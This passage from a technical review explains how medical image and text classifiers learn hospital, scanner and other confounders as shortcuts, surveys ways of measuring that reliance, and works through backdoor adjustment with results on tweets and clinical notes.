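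Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. In one setting, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The researchers trained networks on 3,200 artificial examples and probed them with 900 points covering all combinations of the two features, including those where the features predicted different labels. Some reliance on the weaker predictor can be justified, so they measured only how far each network's reliance exceeded that of the statistically best classifier. The networks relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models had almost none of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

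They found the same with images. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one of the two features. A standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the poorer predictor. Hospital marks may have a similar advantage, because a colour cast or a scanner's image processing affects the whole picture, whereas an early tumour may occupy only a small part of it. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of a chest X-ray.

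The preference for simple features can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment in which networks received one simple feature and 249 complex ones, with enough data to learn the complex features. Scrambling all the complex features left the AUROC at 100%, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to 50%.

Simplicity also affects which features a network learns first. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate handwritten digits below 5 from higher ones, with the digit's colour as the shortcut. The networks picked up the colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the bias towards colour, while using fewer images in each training step weakened it.

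*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) tracked a network as it learned to detect pneumothorax in the NIH X-rays, where many positive images show a chest drain that the network can use as a shortcut. Signs of the shortcut appeared in the network's early layers during the first pass through the training data, but the usual accuracy and AUROC curves did not reveal it.

Researchers disagree about whether the bias is inevitable. Hermann and colleagues argue from a mathematical approximation of wide two-layer networks that nonlinear architectures inevitably produce it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) offers a partial counterexample. In its experiment, each image joined a picture of a digit to a more complex photograph, and a network with standard nonlinear units relied mostly on the digits. Changing only the nonlinear function inside the units could shift the preference towards either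 half. But this did not remove shortcut learning completely, and with enough training the network came to rely mainly on the simple features again. A developer using this approach also has to know which feature the network should prefer.

### Equal scores from different features

Sometimes the training data do not determine which feature a network should use. If the disease rates in the running example are 87.5% and 12.5%, the mark and the sign each match the diagnosis exactly 80% of the time. One network could follow the sign and another the mark, and both would score 80% on a test set from the same hospitals. If the rates were swapped, the network that follows the sign would still score 80%, but the one that follows the mark would score only 20%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularized the name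 underspecification for this problem. Which network a developer gets may depend on chance details of training, such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's random starting values and the order of the training cases.

Changing only the random seed can greatly alter how a network represents images. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained several networks on the same 121,135 chest X-rays to recognise 13 findings, varying only the seed. For each of 2,500 new X-rays, they listed the ten images that each network represented as most similar to it. Two of the smaller networks shared on average only 6.2% of these neighbours, and 10.0% with a second training recipe. Chance agreement would be 0.4%. Networks trained by other methods, most of which used no diagnostic labels, shared between 41% and 80%.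 A network's agreement with the others was not significantly related to its accuracy, so high accuracy did not guarantee that it represented the images as other networks did.

This is indirect evidence for underspecification, because two networks can arrange images differently and still base a diagnosis on the same features. In a separate test on 18 public models, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted a linear translation between pairs of models. Classifiers built on one model kept 98.7% of their AUROC after translation to another. The models evidently contained much of the same diagnostic information, even though images had different neighbours in different models. To find out whether two networks depend on different features, researchers have to change the features or their link to the diagnosis.

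### Varying the confounding in chest X-rays

In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel directly varied the link between age group and pneumonia in the training data. They combined X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, with X-rays of adults from the NIH, and trained networks to detect pneumonia. In the balanced training set, healthy children, sick children, healthy adults and sick adults each made up a quarter of the images. In the others, 85%, 95% or all of the pneumonia images came from one age group, and the same share of the healthy images came from the other. For each percentage, the researchers built one set in which children supplied more of the pneumonia images and one in which adults did. The final test set was always balanced.

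| Share of pneumonia images from one age group | AUROC among children | AUROC among adults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 98.9% | 77.0% |
| 85% | 98.9% and 99.0% | 74.8% and 73.2% |
| 95% | 98.3% and 98.0% | 68.4% and 69.6% |
| 100% | 81.2% and 76.5% | 55.5% and 53.5% |

As the confounding in the training set grew stronger, the networks tended to score higher on test images with the same confounding, but they did worse on the balanced test. With complete confounding, they correctly classified nearly all cases of the kinds they had seen in training, such as sick children and healthy adults, but at most 4% of the kinds they had not seen. Three different network architectures gave almost identical results.

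Sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the network detects, fell much faster than AUROC. When only 15% of the pneumonia images in training came from adults, the networks detected 3.8% of the adults with pneumonia, compared with 75.3% after balanced training. Bayes' rule explains most of this gap. If 15% of the adults in the training data are sick, a sign must be at least 5.7 times as common in sick adults as in healthy ones for the probability of pneumonia to reach 50%. The AUROC of 77.0% suggests that few signs in the adult images were that clear. The disease was much easier to see in children, and in the corresponding case sensitivity fell only from 88.0% to 77.2%. Confounding therefore did the most damage where the true signs were weak, as in the running example.

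The two sources differed in country, scanner and image processing as well as age, so the experiment cannot show which of these the networks used. AUROC may have fallen under complete confounding because the networks had a perfect shortcut, or because no age group in the training data included both sick and healthy patients.

### Pretrained medical models

Many developers no longer train a diagnostic network from scratch. They start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a big collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that most of these models still encode which hospital an image came from, despite their broad training.

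de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models for microscope images of tissue on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres. With embeddings from the model Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer 83.0% of the time. The researchers also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2.

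Other kinds of images give similar results. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used the embeddings to predict which of 15 manufacturers had made a chest X-ray scanner, with 85.7% accuracy. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would be right 31.9% of the time. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) examined two models for functional MRI, which records brain activity. Classifiers using one model's embeddings were 90% to 94% accurate at identifying which of nine sites had scanned a person, but only 65% to 68% accurate at identifying whether the person had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

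Embeddings can contain information about the site even without pretraining. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested this on structural brain scans from six sites, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two pretrained models scored 0.95 and 0.93 for identifying the site, and a copy of the same network with random parameters scored 0.96. The raw scan, shrunk to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 points and used without any network, scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for the patient's sex. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings hardly changed the result. The information about the site was already in the scans, and pretraining did not remove it.

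Encoding the hospital does harm only if the classifier uses that information. Tao and colleagues showed that this can easily happen. ADHD classifiers reached 77% and 72% accuracy at two individual sites, and 61% when the researchers pooled the two. When all the patients came from one site and all the healthy people from the other, accuracy rose to 100%, whichever site supplied the patients. ADHD itself was no easier to detect, so the gain must have come from recognising the site.

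*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of whether classifiers use the confounder. It covers six tissue models and four cancer datasets, each with slides from two centres. The researchers increased the association between centre and diagnosis in the training data in five steps from none to complete, while keeping the number of slides fixed. The test slides never had this association. Accuracy on them generally fell as the association in the training data grew, which means the classifiers had come to depend on the centre.

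Averaged over all strengths of association and all four datasets, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two diagnoses) was 76% to 85% for two models that had learned from images together with text, and 65% to 72% for four that had learned from images alone. These averages reflect general skill as well as resistance to the shortcut. However, the two image-and-text models held up notably well on one of the breast cancer datasets even when the association was strong. Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between centres, but it lowered average balanced accuracy in 34 of 48 comparisons.

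*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more favourable results. It varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours under controlled conditions and found several foundation models robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. This is compatible with the findings of Carretero and colleagues, because a classifier may perform well on images from a new scanner if scanner and diagnosis were unrelated in its training data, but still learn the shortcut if they were linked.

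The scanner can affect a classifier's predicted probabilities even when the classifier ranks cases about equally well. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that scanned identical slides on different devices. The AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed largely the same, but the match between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates changed with the scanner, so a fixed cut-off could give the same tissue a different diagnosis. Larger models, and models trained on more data, were not reliably more robust.

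## How reliance on a confounder is measured

A network can encode the hospital, meaning that its internal features are enough to identify the hospital, without using that information for the diagnosis. It can also use the information without causing harm at another hospital, if the first hospital's marks correlate with the disease in the same way there. Encoding, use and harm therefore need separate evidence. *ShortKit-ML*, a software toolkit for detecting shortcuts, describes shortcut research as largely parallel traditions, which may be one reason people confuse the three.

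### Predicting the confounder from internal features

The usual test of whether a network encodes a confounder is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the confounder from the trained network's features. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues probed a network they had trained to recognise Parkinson's disease on brain scans from 41 centres. They replaced its last layer with a new linear one, froze the rest, and trained the new layer to predict the patient's sex, the scanner model or the centre. Because the other layers were frozen, any information the probe found was already in the network's features.

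The network diagnosed Parkinson's disease with 74% accuracy on 402 test scans. The probes correctly predicted sex for 75% of the scans, the scanner model (one of 19) for 79%, and the centre for 71%. The result for sex is only 10 percentage points better than always predicting "male", because 65% of the test scans came from men.

A probe can also predict the hospital from signs of the disease itself. In the running example, 90% of the patients at hospital A and 10% of those at hospital B are sick. If a network's features contained the true sign and no trace of the scanner mark, a probe could still identify the right hospital for 74% of patients, because the sign indicates disease and most sick patients are at A. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, avoid this problem by training a separate probe for each diagnosis. Among sick patients alone, the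 sign is unrelated to the hospital. They do not do this for causal prediction tasks, where the diagnosis may be a collider.

### From encoding to use

Souza and colleagues then examined whether the probes' answers were related to the disease. The answers for centre and scanner were, but those for sex were not (p = 0.676). A mediation analysis then divided the association between the true and the predicted diagnosis into a part that passes through the predicted centre or scanner and a part that does not. The two parts were about equal for the centre (1.50 and 1.49), but for the scanner the part passing through it was smaller (0.73, against 2.00). The network therefore probably used the centre and the scanner but not sex, although it encoded sex too. One source of scans had supplied only healthy people, so information about the source could help predict the diagnosis. However, this evidence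 is only statistical. The probe and the diagnosis draw on the same features, so the two could be associated without one influencing the other.

The Con-score, which Rane, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DeepRepViz*, propose, combines encoding and use in one number:

$$\text{Con-score} = R^2 \times |\cos\theta|$$

R² is the share of the variation in the confounder that a linear model can explain from the network's last internal features. θ is the angle between the direction in feature space that predicts the confounder and the direction that the network's final layer uses to predict the diagnosis. If the features encode the hospital perfectly but the two directions are at right angles, R² is 1 and the score is 0.

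Rane and colleagues applied the Con-score to three prediction tasks with brain scans from about 12,000 people. Sex had a Con-score of 0.35 in a network that distinguished chronic alcohol users from other people, and age had a Con-score of 0.3 in one that predicted how fast people complete trail making, a cognitive test.

The conference published its reviews, in which the reviewers disagreed sharply. One recommended a strong reject because the paper had no quantitative evaluation and the score covers only confounders that someone has recorded. Another objected that a high score might reflect a legitimate and important feature. Rane and colleagues conceded that the score does not distinguish a confounder from a mediator, and described a high score as necessary but not sufficient for confounding. But a high score is not necessary either, because R² measures only linear encoding. A network that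 rated both the youngest and the oldest patients as high-risk could rely heavily on age and still score close to 0.

Removing the confounder's influence from the features gives stronger evidence that a classifier uses it. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, did this for a Parkinson's classifier with scans of 426 patients and 409 healthy people from nine sites. They trained a causal generative model, which learns how the variables in an assumed causal graph produce the data. They used it to estimate what the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer would have been without the site's influence, then had the classifier diagnose from those values.

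Removing the site lowered the AUROC from 74% to 65%, while removing sex changed it by 0.4 points. More than a third of the network's advantage over chance therefore seems to have come from recognising the site. That conclusion holds only if the generative model removed nothing but the site. If some sites had patients with more advanced disease, the model could easily have removed signs of the disease too. The 9-point drop was also measured on data from these nine sites, and the loss could be larger at a hospital where the association between site and diagnosis is reversed.

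### Auditing a dataset before training

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), searches medical datasets for possible shortcuts. Drenkow and colleagues describe it in the primary paper, and ICT Health reported on it in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026). An earlier method for medical images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used the same two measures.

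The first measure, utility, is the mutual information between a recorded attribute A and the diagnosis Y:

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. A network can use an attribute, such as which scanner took the image, as a shortcut only if the attribute is both detectable in the image and linked to the disease.

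Drenkow and colleagues audited 25,331 skin images that doctors had labelled as malignant or benign conditions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height can indicate which camera or clinic produced an image, though it has nothing to do with cancer itself. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have detected the original height from other traces. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a value was missing, such as a temperature reading.

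To express these risks as a loss of performance, Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artificial mark into the data and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis in training. They then tested the networks on data where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. With a mark as informative as the attributes at the top of the table, AUROC fell by about 20 points. This is an approximate worst case for a mark that is always visible. An audit cannot establish whether a particular network uses the camera, and it covers only recorded attributes. ICT Health gives the example of a clinic that often placed rulers in its photographs, but the paper's audit did not include rulers. Experts also have to judge which high-ranking attributes are real risk factors.

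### Balanced and inverted test sets

If the confounder is recorded, researchers can change its correlation with the diagnosis in the test data without altering the network. They group the test cases by diagnosis and confounder, then draw equal numbers from each group to make a balanced test set, or reverse the training proportions to make an inverted one. In the running example, a network that relies on the scanner mark scores 82% on ordinary test data, 50% on a balanced set and 18% on an inverted set, while one that relies on the true sign scores 80% on all three.

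This test measures the network's behavior without requiring a theory of its internal features, but it needs enough patients in the rare combinations. A hospital with 500 test images and a disease rate of 10% can contribute only 50 sick patients, and if every sick patient came from one hospital, no balanced set is possible. A score on an inverted set does not predict performance in practice, because few real hospitals will reverse the training association completely.

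Patients with a suspected shortcut, such as a chest drain in pneumothorax patients, may also differ in other ways from patients without it. For this reason, Weng, Pegios and colleagues do not rely on comparisons between such groups in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*.

### Editing only the confounder

Editing an image avoids this problem because the patient stays the same. In the running example, adding the scanner mark to an image makes the best classifier for the training data raise its probability of disease from 47% to 95% when the true sign is present, and from 5% to 53% when it is absent. Adding the mark would not change the output of a network that relied only on the true sign.

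DeGrave and colleagues could swap left/right markers by copying a patch of the image, but removing a pacemaker requires filling in the anatomy behind it. Weng and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They add noise to a chest X-ray, and the model removes it while a separate classifier guides the result towards an image without a pacemaker. A penalty keeps the result close to the original, and an automatically generated mask limits the changes to a small region. In their illustration, the edit lowered the disease probability given by the network under test from 0.80 to 0.19.

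They also designed a check on the method itself, using training sets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the diseased images contained the shortcut. If the method works, removing the shortcut should change predictions more for networks trained on the more biased sets.

An edited image is only as good as the model that edits it. If the model also shrinks the heart while removing the pacemaker, the prediction may change because of the heart. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, measured such errors on brain images of 2,002 simulated people, for whom they could compute the correct edit. They write the correct change to the pixels as z and the model's change as z̃, and calculate

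$$E = \frac{\tilde z \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\lVert \tilde z \rVert^2 - (E\,\lVert z \rVert)^2}$$

E measures how fully the model made the intended change, and A measures the amount of unintended change. A perfect edit has E = 1 and A = 0.

The task was to add a small deformation in one part of the brain. A model called HVAE mostly changed only that part. Another, called MACAW, also changed areas throughout the brain in the example the paper shows, and it generally had higher values of A. The usual check, in which a classifier judges whether the edit succeeded, would still have led a researcher to choose MACAW, the worse editor, because the classifier accepted 98.0% of MACAW's images and 83.9% of HVAE's.

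The edit also depends on the causal graph that the researchers assume. Making a patient older in a brain scan should also shrink the brain, as ageing does, but should not change the patient's sex. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compared three kinds of generative model on artificial images of handwritten digits with known causal relations. One kind changed the chosen variable but not its effects. Another treated the relations as having no direction and also changed the variable's causes. The third kind followed the causal graph and correctly left the causes unchanged. Researchers cannot check an edit this way on real medical images, because nobody knows the true distribution.

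### Heat maps

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. It can raise suspicion of a confounder, for example by highlighting a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but it doesn't show what information the network found there. *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (2019) describes this problem in brain scans, where a highlighted region may reflect either the disease or normal ageing if the patients are older than the healthy volunteers.

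Weng and colleagues add that someone has to inspect heat maps one by one, and that many competing explanations can fit the same prediction. The maps are also of little use for detecting a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a scanner's contrast.

### Retraining with different information

Researchers can also vary how strongly a network encodes a sensitive attribute such as age. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) do this by training networks with a second output that predicts the attribute, then strengthening or weakening that second task. If the performance gap between patient groups grows and shrinks with the encoding, a shortcut is the likely cause. In radiology and dermatology tasks, they found some gaps that shortcuts did not explain, and removing a shortcut would not close those. The method compares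 retrained versions of a network, so it is less informative about a finished product that a hospital has bought.

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, instead destroy the signs of disease and see how much a network can still learn. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each X-ray, the time points of each electrocardiogram (ECG), or the words and letters of each clinical note. An expert can no longer read the result, but it retains the overall mix of bright and dark pixels, which often differs between scanners. The researchers train one network on the original data and another on the shuffled data, then estimate the AUROC at a new hospital as

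$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

Any above-chance score on shuffled data therefore counts as evidence of a shortcut that will not generalize. The study covered 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. The table shows some of its results.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Shuffled data | Estimate | Actual result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 85% | 63% | 73% | 73% (Stanford) |
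| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 79% | 57% | 72% | 77% (Boston) |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 99% | 80% | 68% | 64% |
| CT scans, lung disease | 95% | 85% | 60% | 66% |
| ECGs | 90% | 88% | 52% | 70% |
| Discharge summaries | 72% | 63% | 59% | 58% |

On average, the ordinary test overestimated the AUROC elsewhere by 20 points, while the new estimate was 4 points too low. The new estimate's error ranged from 4 points too high for COVID-19 to 18 points too low for the ECGs. For the Stanford X-rays, the ordinary test score was closer than the new estimate to the AUROC elsewhere.

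The formula assumes that a network trained on intact images uses everything a network can learn from shuffled ones. It may not do so if the true signs of disease are easy to see. Ong Ly and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling misses shortcuts that depend only on arrangement. If one hospital put its marker in the left corner and another put the same marker in the right, shuffling would remove the difference.

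### Testing at another hospital

An external test set, from a hospital that supplied no training data, gives the most direct evidence of harm. It does not show why performance changed, since the new hospital may also have harder cases or different labelling rules. In Ong Ly and colleagues' study, the network trained on the Boston X-rays scored 76% on the NIH images and 73% on Stanford's, possibly because the NIH cases were less complex.

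External tests can also miss a shortcut. Suppose two new hospitals use the same scanners as A and B in the running example and have the same disease rates. A network that follows the scanner mark will score 82% there too. Similarly, a network that detects chest drains will still appear to detect pneumothorax at any hospital where most of the pneumothorax images come from treated patients. Testing at more hospitals will not reveal the shortcut if they all share the practice that links the confounder to the disease.

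The ECG result may be a case of this. When Ong Ly and colleagues tested their shuffled-data networks on shuffled data from other sources, the average AUROC was 52%, so almost none of the performance carried over. For the ECGs it was 60%. Both ECG datasets came from Schiller devices, so they may share a shortcut. But one of the diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often raises the voltages in an ECG, and shuffling the time points does not remove that sign. A good external score would not distinguish between these explanations.

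## Backdoor adjustment when the confounder is recorded

If a network relies on signs of which hospital an image came from, developers can try to correct for this when they have recorded each image's hospital. Backdoor adjustment estimates the probability of disease given the image separately for each hospital, then averages the estimates using the same hospital weights for every image.

### The criterion and the formula

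A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, which Pearl introduced in 1995, if it contains no consequence of X and blocks every backdoor path, meaning every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The adjustment formula follows in two steps. Splitting the cases by their value of Z gives

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P(z \mid do(x)).$$

Setting X from outside can change only the consequences of X, and Z contains none of them, so P(z|do(x)) = P(z). Among cases with the same z, no backdoor path is open, so any remaining association between X and Y is an effect of X, and P(y|do(x), z) = P(y|x, z). Therefore

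$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

The ordinary conditional probability splits in the same way:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x).$$

Backdoor adjustment differs from ordinary conditioning only in using P(z) instead of P(z|x). If Z is the hospital, P(z|x) is the share of images like x that come from hospital z, so any trace of the hospital in the image shifts the estimate towards that hospital's disease rate. P(z) is the hospital's share of all images, which is the same for every patient.

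In the running example, hospitals A and B have disease rates of 90% and 10%. For an image with the true sign, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{sign}, A) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.973$$

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{sign}, B) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.308.$$

The scanner mark drops out of both calculations because it is unrelated to the disease within each hospital. Each hospital supplies half of the images, so the adjusted estimate is (0.973 + 0.308)/2 = 0.64 with the sign and (0.692 + 0.027)/2 = 0.36 without it.

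| Image | Share of such images from A | Ordinary estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign and mark | 96% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| sign, no mark | 24% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| mark, no sign | 76% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| neither | 4% | 0.05 | 0.36 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the adjusted classifier predicts disease whenever the sign is present. Its accuracy is 80% whether the disease rates stay at 90% and 10%, become equal or swap, while the best classifier for the training data scores 82%, 50% and 18% in those cases. Adjustment lowers accuracy by two points if the rates don't change. It ranks patients correctly here, but 0.64 is not the right probability of disease for a patient with the sign, because the disease causes the image and not the reverse.

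### Landeiro and Culotta's algorithm

Landeiro and Culotta turned the formula into a classification method in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), where it raised accuracy from 60% to 81% in one setting. They developed it further in their 2018 paper. Their aim is a classifier that stays accurate under confounding shift, and they draw no causal conclusions from it. The method requires the value of the confounder for every training case, but not for new cases. It has three steps:

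1. Add the confounder to the inputs and fit a classifier for P(y|x, z). Landeiro and Culotta use logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.
2. Estimate P(z) by counting how often each value of the confounder occurs in the training data.
3. For a new case, run the classifier once with each possible value of the confounder, then average the results using P(z) as weights.

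The first step addresses omitted-variable bias. A regression that omits the hospital gives the scanner mark a weight of β₂δ₁, but one that includes the hospital can assign that weight to the hospital instead. The third step then prevents the hospital's weight from favouring one patient over another.

In practice, the regression may leave part of the weight on the mark. Text classifiers have thousands of inputs, often one per word, and developers usually add an L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is smaller when an effect is spread over every input that can carry it, so if gender is the confounder, words typical of women will keep some of the weight that belongs to gender.

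The scaling parameter v reduces this leakage. Landeiro and Culotta add one input for each of the confounder's two values. The input for the case's own value equals v, and the other equals 0. If v is 10 instead of 1, a weight one-tenth as large has the same effect on the prediction and incurs one-hundredth of the penalty. Using the recorded confounder to explain the label then incurs a smaller penalty than using the words correlated with it.

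A short calculation shows how much v helps. Suppose that k yes-or-no features of the input each reveal a two-valued confounder perfectly. Let the two confounder inputs have weights t and −t, and let each of the k features have weight w. Their combined effect on the weighted sum is 2vt + kw, and the penalty is proportional to 2t² + kw². For a given effect, the penalty is smallest when t = vw, which leaves the k features with a share of

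$$\frac{k}{k + 2v^2}.$$

With one such feature, a third of the confounder's effect remains on the feature if v is 1, but only 0.5% if v is 10. With 1,000 such features, 83% remains even if v is 10.

Landeiro and Culotta describe the method as deliberate undertraining. Undertraining is normally a fault in which one very predictive input keeps the weights of the others too small. They mention a self-driving system that was trained on roads with a prominent ditch alongside and performed poorly on roads without one. In their method, the confounder plays the same role as the ditch during training, but the averaging step cancels its influence on predictions for new cases.

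To choose v, they resample the training data into many pairs of sets with different amounts of confounding shift, then pick the value that best balances a high average score with a small spread of scores. Weighting the two equally gave v = 10 on their Twitter data.

### Results on text

The Twitter task was to predict whether 6,000 users lived in New York or Los Angeles from their tweets, with gender as the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta varied the association between gender and city separately in the training and test data, but kept the overall shares of each gender and city fixed. When the correlation changed by at least 0.6 between training and test, adjustment with v = 10 was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, and adjustment with v = 1 was about 5 points more accurate. When the correlation did not change, adjustment with v = 10 was about 2 points less accurate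 than ordinary logistic regression.

The weights show how this happened. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, adjustment pushed the weights of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" almost to zero. Words that indicate the city, such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers", kept most of their weight.

One comparison method predicts the label and confounder together and then sums over the confounder, which amounts to weighting by P(z|x) instead of P(z). Under strong shift, it was up to 30 points less accurate than adjustment with v = 10. Landeiro and Culotta attribute its generally poor results to the difficulty of learning the label and confounder jointly from limited data, so the different weights may not explain the whole gap.

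The effect was smaller for film reviews. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews, and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Only about 18% of the films were horror, so confounding could affect relatively few reviews. Across the film and Twitter tasks, adjustment with v = 10 did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression at 19 levels of shift and worse at 8, with no significant difference at 5.

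The researchers created these shifts by resampling, but they also found shifts that arose naturally. They trained classifiers to predict the party of members of the US Congress from tweets from late 2013, then tested them on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet concerned healthcare, and its correlation with party changed by up to 0.4 over time. When the change was largest, ordinary logistic regression's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, had fallen from 0.785 to 0.64. The adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher.

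Adjustment can also make a classifier worse. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive while adjusting for two confounders at once. Adjusting for the business's location and for whether it sold food improved F1 by up to 15% over ordinary logistic regression, and never reduced it by more than 2%. When they replaced location with the reviewer's gender, adjustment did slightly worse than ordinary logistic regression under shifts in gender.

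This over-adjustment probably occurred because gender was hard to predict from the reviews. A classifier trained to do so reached an F1 of only 0.64. δ₁ in the omitted-variable formula was therefore close to zero, and there was almost no bias to remove. The extra inputs for gender still predicted the label in the training data, so the classifier could overfit to them. Before adjusting for a variable that correlates with the diagnosis, developers should therefore also check that it can be predicted from the input, which the detectability measure in a dataset audit tests.

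### Clinical notes from two sources

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) provides a test closer to diagnosis. It used 4,405 social-history sections from clinical notes, which describe matters such as a patient's housing, work and substance use. Of these, 2,528 came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database. The notes recorded current or past drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington cases and 19.8% of the MIMIC cases. The gap probably has more to do with how researchers selected the notes for annotation than with any real difference between the patients.

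Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 notes at a time and tested them on 500 others. In the training data, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive for drug abuse. They varied each source's share of the notes and the ratio between the two rates in the test data, which gave 1,287 settings, and repeated each setting five times. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises what share of the flagged notes are true cases at each level of sensitivity. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of notes that are positive.

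They represented the text in two ways. One simply records which words occur in a note. The other uses Sentence-BERT, a pretrained network that turns the text into 384 numbers. With v = 10, adjustment had these effects:

| Change in the test data | Word indicators | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse much more common in MIMIC notes | gain of 0.02 to 0.04 | gain of 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Drug abuse even more concentrated in Washington notes | loss of 0.01 to 0.02 | loss of 0.01 to 0.02 |

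Ding and colleagues treat the difference between directions as an open question about where the method applies. But much of the difference is expected, because the second change strengthens the association already in the training data and so makes the shortcut more accurate. If the disease rates in the running example moved from 90% and 10% to 95% and 5%, a classifier that followed the scanner mark would be right 86% of the time, while one that followed the sign would still be right only 80% of the time. Adjustment is useful when developers expect the association to weaken or reverse, or don't know which way it will change.

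Adjustment improved the Sentence-BERT classifier more because the shifts had hurt the unadjusted version more. Even after adjustment, its score varied more across the shifts than the adjusted word-based classifier's did, so the larger gain does not mean that adjustment worked better on Sentence-BERT.

The later paper *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* compared these representations with embeddings from Llama 2, a large language model. It measured robustness by the slope of AUPRC against the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates, where a slope of zero means the shift has no effect. In one setting, adjustment reduced the size of the Sentence-BERT slope from 0.035 to 0.005. Adjustment helped Llama 2 relatively little because there was less to correct. However, Llama 2's slopes without adjustment were only slightly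 flatter than those of word indicators (0.013 against 0.016 in one setting), so pretraining on a vast amount of text had given little protection by itself.

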